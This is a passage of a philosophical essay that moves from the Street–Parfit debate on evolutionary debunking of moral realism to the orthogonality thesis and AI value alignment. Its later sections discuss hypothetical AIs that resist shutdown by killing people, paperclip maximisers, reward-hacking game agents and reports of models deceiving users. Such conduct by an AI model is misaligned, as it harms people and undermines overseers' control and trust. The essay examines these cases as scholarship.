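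Sepielli isn't satisfied with this. He points out that we can give a constitutive explanation of how we perceive ordinary objects, and that we would be puzzled and less confident in our senses if we couldn't. He asks why ethics should be any different. It is a good question, because the comparison with perception shows that Street isn't setting an impossible standard.

Chappell's best answer is probably his comparison with induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone could think that the sun's having risen every day so far is evidence that it won't rise tomorrow. We can't explain why we are right and he is wrong without assuming something about which patterns continue, but few people think that they should therefore stop expecting sunrises. If induction can do without a constitutive explanation, perhaps ethics can too. However, we use induction to test almost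 everything else and can hardly live without it, whereas we could live without the belief that our values are true independently of us. Street thinks that we would have much the same values if we gave up that belief.

### Knowledge through the right psychology

Chappell also offers his own account of how realists could know moral truths. He thinks some ways of thinking are fitting, meaning that they correspond to the normative facts. Someone with a fitting psychology expects the sun to rise and treats pain as bad, at least until she finds reason for doubt. If she reasons from these starting points to a true conclusion, she knows it, even if she can't prove to Caligula that she started in the right place. She also sees what makes slavery wrong and would recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar case. A person who automatically repeated that slavery is wrong, with no idea why, would have a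 true belief but not knowledge.

On this account, realists have to admit that they are lucky, but Chappell distinguishes two kinds of luck. Someone has reason to distrust her way of thinking if it got the right answer by luck, but not if she was lucky to acquire a good way of thinking. In the discussion of his 2018 reply to Parfit, Chappell imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. He thinks that if the duplicate works through a proof, the duplicate's belief in its conclusion is perfectly justified, even though his ability to do mathematics at all was a fluke.

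This is convincing as an account of what moral knowledge would be if we had it. But we trust the duplicate because we already know that Euler was good at mathematics. If lightning had created a thousand confident mathematicians who all disagreed, and we knew only that we were one of them, we would want to know which one. Chappell replies that we have no neutral way to find out, and that the same is true of our most basic standards of reasoning. His view shows that realists could have moral knowledge, but it can't reassure someone who doubts that they have it.

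### The hypnotist's coin

Chappell thinks Parfit gained nothing by singling out evolution, and made his view depend on an unsettled scientific question. Parfit conceded that evolution could discredit our normative beliefs, so he relied on showing that it hadn't produced most of them. But if evolution didn't produce these beliefs, some other natural cause did, such as upbringing or culture. Since Parfit's normative truths have no effects, they didn't help produce the beliefs in that case either.

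Chappell considers whether Parfit had a special reason to distrust selection among individuals, which we might expect to make people selfish. But selfishness is objectionable because of what selfish people value, not because of where their values came from. If selection gave us our values, it also gave us our concern for others. So anyone who accepts these values has no reason to think that selection gave us the wrong ones. If we set all values aside, we have no way to tell whether it did.

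Parfit answered in the third volume that we don't know enough about the other possible causes of our normative beliefs to assume that they are all unrelated to the truth. He thought evolution was suspect because it would have given us the same beliefs whether or not they were true. In his example, we discover that we believe incest between siblings is wrong only because a hypnotist flipped a coin to decide whether to make us believe that it is wrong or that it isn't. Parfit thought that we could then no longer assume that our belief was true.

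Chappell replied in 2018 that no natural cause could pass Parfit's test. If normative truths have no effects, any cause would have produced the same beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. This applies even to careful moral reasoning, which also happens in our brains. Chappell suggests asking only whether a cause tends to give us true beliefs, and he thinks evolution might do so in a social species like ours. In the hypnotist case, he agrees that we can't just assume that incest is wrong, but he thinks we couldn't assume it before we learned about the coin either. We have to look for good reasons for the belief, and if we find some, it doesn't matter how we came to hold it.

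Chappell seems right about the test but is less convincing about the hypnotist. Suppose we had looked for reasons to think that incest is wrong, found none, and kept believing it only because it seemed obvious. Learning about the coin toss should then make us less confident. Parfit could explain this without his test by saying that a coin toss could easily have gone the other way. That isn't obviously true of the process that led us to think agony is bad, since almost any animal that can be injured is better off hating agony. However, this explanation would help Parfit only if he withdrew his concession, because it would mean that evolution doesn't discredit the belief in the way the hypnotist does.

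Chappell and Parfit also disagreed about whether actual disagreement matters more than merely possible disagreement. Chappell thinks that actual disagreement matters when it suggests that someone has made a mistake, as when two thermometers give different readings. If two people have reasoned perfectly from different starting points, he sees no reason why it should matter whether one of them is imaginary. Parfit answered that merely possible disagreement is a much weaker challenge, and Chappell objects that Parfit gave no argument for this. But there is an argument for it: if many actual people started with different basic values and reasoned well, that would be evidence that humans often start in the wrong place, and so that any of us may have done so.

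### What Parfit said to Street

Parfit responds that Street's own theory leads to nihilism, the view that nothing matters. According to Katzke, he takes her to claim that each of us has most reason to do whatever our own coherent present attitudes and the other facts together imply.

Parfit asks whether this claim applies to itself. If it doesn't, the claim is a truth about reasons that holds whatever anyone values, and Street has to explain how we could know it. If it does, the claim is true only for people whose values imply it. Street accepts that the claim applies to itself. She told Parfit that a relativist about reasons had "better be one 'all the way down'", because otherwise the problem of how we know truths that hold whatever anyone values will come back.

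Street therefore has to account for Abe, an imagined realist whose beliefs consistently imply realism. On her view, realism seems to be true for Abe. She admits that this is "an unwelcome, unstable result", though not exactly a contradiction. Chappell adds that many realists believe they shouldn't torture anyone even if they came to have consistent values that favoured it. If this belief survives scrutiny, Chappell argues, Street's view implies that it is both true and false. So she has to show that realism can't survive scrutiny from any standpoint, and Chappell reports that she accepts this.

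Katzke thinks the Darwinian argument can do this for nearly everyone, because it shows that realism undermines itself. His exception is Gabe, who believes that the right act is whatever gives him an evolutionary advantage, so he has no reason to think that evolution led him away from the truth. But Chappell himself may be a harder case for Street than Gabe. He believes that what is right differs from what spreads our genes, and he has heard the whole argument. But he starts out very confident that pain is bad, and nobody has shown that he is inconsistent.

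Parfit also denies that being true for someone is a way of being true. Suppose we said belief in God is true for theists and false for atheists. If all the atheists died out, the belief would be true for everyone, but that wouldn't tell us whether God exists. Katzke replies that reasons may be different. If some value followed from what every possible agent is committed to, it would make little sense to ask whether it was also true for things that aren't agents. This might help a Kantian, but Street doesn't think any such commitment rules out Caligula.

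Street accepts that some conceivable agents would have reason to torture a child for fun, but replies that "most real life human beings have no such reasons". Parfit thinks this concedes too much, because if Caligula is making no mistake, then neither are we, and our deepest values are no longer convictions about anything.

Street answered with a story about a creature that values its own survival and that of its offspring. If the offspring depend on it for food, then given that it values their survival, it is correct to value its own. Parfit pointed out that this makes the creature's survival valuable only as a means. He concluded that on Street's view we can be wrong about what is useful, but never about what is worth having for its own sake. Katzke thinks Parfit's conclusion is too strong, because basic values can also conflict. For example, a creature can't consistently value both its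 own death and the survival of all creatures.

Katzke is right, but the conflict shows only that the creature has to give something up, not which value was the mistake. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, gives five objections to the supposed strengths of Street's theory. Two of these strengths are that it makes no substantive assumptions about value and that it still allows people to be mistaken about what is true for them. It is hard to have both when basic values conflict. If the theory assumes nothing about which values matter, only the creature's other values can settle the conflict, and they may not. Even if they do, Street can't say that Caligula is wrong, which is what Parfit most wanted to say.

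Chappell takes this as a reason to reject Street's principle about explanations. He is more confident that even people who love pain shouldn't torture others than he is of any principle about what makes a belief reliable. Street would reply that she is questioning that confidence.

### Can Street's argument get started?

Vavova objected that Street must either rely on beliefs about value herself or accept a scepticism that would extend to our senses. In *The limits of rational belief revision* (2021), which Katzke discusses, Vavova adds that if Street may assume that useful and true moral beliefs sometimes differ, realists may use other obvious moral truths to correct any distortion caused by natural selection.

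Katzke replies that Street needn't make this assumption, because realists already make it. He adds that realists can't escape the dilemma by rejecting it, since they would then have to hold that whatever spreads our genes is right. Street can also accept the assumption in her own sense, because our considered values often condemn what would spread our genes. Vavova argues that this makes constructivists vulnerable too, since anyone who thinks there is more to morality than reproduction has to worry about evolution's influence. Katzke answers that this influence is a source of error only if moral truths are independent of our values.

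These replies protect Street from contradicting herself, but they don't answer the charge of general scepticism. To answer it, she can use the principle that Chappell attributes to her, and ask whether anything about the nature of a subject explains how we could be reliable about it. This doesn't require independent support for every belief. Our beliefs about physical objects pass this test, because such objects affect our senses, while beliefs about Parfit's normative truths seem to fail it. But induction may fail it as well. Street can reply that our reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes, as she thinks they do, but a realist who finds that view incredible when applied to evidence has little reason to accept it when applied to agony.

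## What the exchange means for the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, much like Street's eccentrics who live to count blades of grass. The thesis matters to people who worry about AI because a very capable machine with such a goal might destroy us in pursuing it. Some realists answer that the machine would discover what really matters and change its goal. Street and Parfit weren't writing about machines, so we can only infer how their views bear on this answer.

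### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, not which goals machines are likely to have or how hard it would be to give them good ones.

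Bostrom discusses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The man might, for example, be very good at arranging for all his painful operations to fall on a Tuesday. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Parfit is right about the man's reasons.

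David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn what is good and have no desire to do it. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a machine might have a desire that overrides them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

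Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He points out that anyone who denies it has to believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one with that goal. Armstrong also distinguishes incompleteness, the claim that machines we build could never have certain goals, from convergence, the claim that every superintelligent machine we build would end up with one of a few goals. Anyone who expects all such machines to become moral has to assume convergence, which would have to occur even if the designers saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it.

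### The realist objection

A forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives the objection in six steps, which come down to three claims:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone values.
2. A sufficiently capable mind would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The objection depends on all three claims being true. If the first is 70 per cent likely, and each of the others is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 34 per cent.

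The post concedes a weak form of the thesis, that an intelligent paperclip maker exists somewhere among all possible designs, but concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. This is more reasonable than claiming that immoral ones are impossible, and it would still be very good news if true.

A moral machine might still be bad for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure is the only thing that matters, such a machine might have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement for this, so the machine would kill us.

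### What each side implies about machines

Street rejects the first claim. On her constructivism, a machine could discover for itself only those truths about value that follow from its own values. If it valued only paperclips, and did so consistently, it would make no mistake in turning us into paperclips. This follows from what she says about Caligula, provided the machine has values in her sense. But on her view we would still have excellent reasons, given our own values, to stop it.

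Her argument also threatens the second claim, even if we accept the first, because training, like evolution, is a natural cause. Engineers choose data and rewards that make a machine useful or profitable, and truths that have no effects can't influence the result. A machine that began with the wrong values could reflect for a very long time and only make those values more consistent.

Parfit defends the first claim, and his prediction that people would not disagree deeply in ideal conditions gives some support to the second. If the prediction held for every mind that can reason, machines would come to agree with us. But extending it from people to all possible minds is a large step. Since his normative truths cause nothing, a machine could predict everything it observes without considering whether anyone has a reason to avoid agony. It would have to learn that people believe they have such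 a reason, because this belief affects what they do, but it could learn this without sharing the belief.

Chappell's defence of realism gives even less support to the second claim. If moral knowledge depends on having the right starting points, as he thinks, a machine could reason perfectly well from different ones and never gain moral knowledge. Chappell himself said in an online discussion that nothing in non-naturalist realism implies that intelligent agents as such will converge on the normative truth. So one can accept both Parfit's kind of realism and the orthogonality thesis.

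The Kantian view that Street rejects is more of a threat to the thesis. If no fully consistent agent could be like Caligula, perhaps none could care only about paperclips. Even then, Bostrom could reply that a machine might be inconsistent in the Kantian sense and still be extremely good at making paperclips.

### The comparison with mathematics

A realist's best reply is probably that machines could discover moral truths the way they discover mathematical ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a correct proof is correct whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds it. She thinks that if moral truths are like this, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them. She doesn't claim certainty, because we don't know what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

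This reply has some force against the worry that normative truths have no effects, since numbers have no effects either and machines are very good at mathematics. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's idea that reason comes as a package also seems to apply. A machine that could do physics, prove theorems and follow any argument we gave it would be oddly limited if it couldn't think about what is worth doing.

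However, a machine has a reason to calculate correctly whatever its goal is. A paperclip maximiser that miscalculates how much wire it needs will make fewer paperclips, but it won't lose any by being wrong about whether paperclips matter. This is Street's objection to the tracking account again, applied to machines instead of our ancestors. A realist could answer that mathematicians also discover useless truths. But mathematicians can check each step of a proof, and a wrong sum will contradict other sums. Wrong values, like Caligula's, needn't contradict anything. The comparison with mathematics makes it plausible that a machine could discover moral truths, but gives us little reason to expect that it would.

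Sekatskaya describes another way for machines to become moral, which doesn't depend on realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because they faced similar problems. In the same way, any beings that have to cooperate might come to accept a rule against killing members of their own group. Sekatskaya sees that this might not protect us from a machine that no longer needed our cooperation and could delete its own moral sense. She thinks it might keep that moral sense if it identified with it, just as most of us would refuse a pill that made us stop caring about babies. This is a good account of how a machine might keep good values, but it applies only to a machine that already has them.

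### Whether moral knowledge would motivate a machine

The third claim is a form of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Parfit gives it little support. Bernard Williams and Simon Blackburn argued against reasons of Parfit's kind on the ground that we find no reasons that necessarily influence everyone. In the third volume, Parfit replied that it can matter greatly whether people act wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts has no effect on them. Psychopaths might have strong reasons not to hurt people and be quite unmoved by those reasons. A superintelligent machine could be like this too, and it would be just as dangerous even if Parfit could call it irrational.

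Many philosophers accept internalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, about 41 per cent towards internalism, and about 45 per cent towards externalism, which denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung adds that realists are probably more likely than others to be externalists, which is a problem for an objection that needs both realism and internalism. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

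Dung therefore considers the strongest form of internalism, on which sincere moral judgements always motivate. He imagines a superintelligent machine that says killing is wrong, and might even write excellent papers on ethics, but turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalists can accept that such a machine is possible and deny that its moral judgement is sincere, though Dung says this isn't comforting. Street similarly denies that Ben really believes what he announces about the moon.

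I think this is a serious problem for the realist objection.

If discovering a moral truth only means being able to state it and argue for it, a machine could discover one without being motivated by it. If it means making a judgement that motivates, the third claim is true by definition, but we no longer have much reason to think that intelligence alone would lead a machine to make such judgements.

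### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that Bostrom's sense of intelligence is too narrow for the use people make of his thesis. The usual argument that AI might wipe us out has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think the argument is invalid because they use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals.

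Their example is a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear such a machine suppose it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Humans can step back from their goals and revise them, so a machine with all our abilities should be able to as well.

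Häggström replies that a machine needs some standard for comparing goals. If a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed its goal. Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals of this kind, and they couldn't if the three realist claims were true.

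Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but they don't show that reflection would lead it to good ones. If reflection means testing values against one another, as Street thinks, a machine with a single goal would have nothing to test it against. A machine with many goals might revise them a great deal, but the goals it ended up with would depend on the ones it started with.

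Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. They can train systems to pursue more or less any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game properly. Dung leaves it open whether engineers could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence by training a system on any reward they chose.

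### Learning morality from human writing

Today's language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how to treat people, rather than starting with a single goal. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, explains why he thinks this makes good outcomes much more likely. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it is so useful for making sense of things.

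Dalrymple has changed his mind twice. Until 2012 he believed that a machine better than us at all thinking would also be better at morality. From 2016 he took systems like AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself, as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without any moral ability. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to make a machine good at strategy involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, which it then "corrects" by finding more coherent explanations. He thinks this is how recent models have come to understand what it is to be good.

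This is a prediction about the machines we are likely to build, and it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Dalrymple made the same point in a later conversation with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, where he called AlphaZero a compelling example of how to build an amoral optimiser. He thinks it is crucial that current models absorbed human literature before they began to pursue goals. He also distinguishes learning what goodness is from acting on it reliably. He accepts that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, and he puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he considers unacceptable.

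Alfour doubts that anyone, human or machine, has found a natural abstraction of good. If morality were like calculus, he would expect us to have a standard definition and reliable methods for whole classes of moral problems. Dalrymple replies that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. This is a fair answer, but Dalrymple's evidence about the models is weak. He says talking to them restored his confidence in the idea, and Alfour objects that the answers people get from models tend to reflect the psychology of the person asking.

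Dalrymple's prediction would also fit Street's view at least as well as Parfit's. If a machine takes its starting values from us and makes them more coherent, we should expect it to reach values close to those we would reach after long reflection. A constructivist can explain this without any independent moral truths. For a realist, the machine will have found the truth only if human values were roughly right to begin with, which is what Street and the realists disagree about.

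### Which values to give an AI

If Street's argument undermines some of our values, we might hesitate to build them into powerful machines. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone choosing values for AI has to consider debunking arguments, even if the arguments are unsound, because they can reasonably affect how confident we are in different moral views. For example, we might discover that people dismiss the interests of digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors. That would be a reason not to build that attitude into AI.

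Dale and Saad think constructivists can't easily avoid these issues by giving machines human values. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she reflected on it with full information, including how the belief evolved. On a constructivist view, the evolutionary facts are then evidence that her belief is false. So constructivists may also have to decide which of our values would survive such reflection.

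Machines will also come across these arguments. Dale and Saad worry that a system with good values might read a debunking argument after its release and abandon those values. They doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since a capable system could find them or work them out. A machine would also see unusually clearly where its values came from. It would know that people helped choose them and that those people were products of natural selection.

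They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little. A mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas responding correctly to a debunking argument wouldn't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a test, they propose giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral views and fake evidence that evolution explains our belief that premature death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person in return for a slightly bigger budget. This might catch some mistakes, but copies of one model could easily fall for the same bad argument, whatever views they were given.

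Whether a machine should be troubled by the origin of its values depends partly on its metaethics. If it believed that its values had to match independent truths and accepted Street's argument, it would have a reason to doubt all of them. If it instead accepted her constructivism, learning that engineers had given it a concern for human life would be no reason to give up that concern, as long as the concern survived scrutiny in light of its other values.
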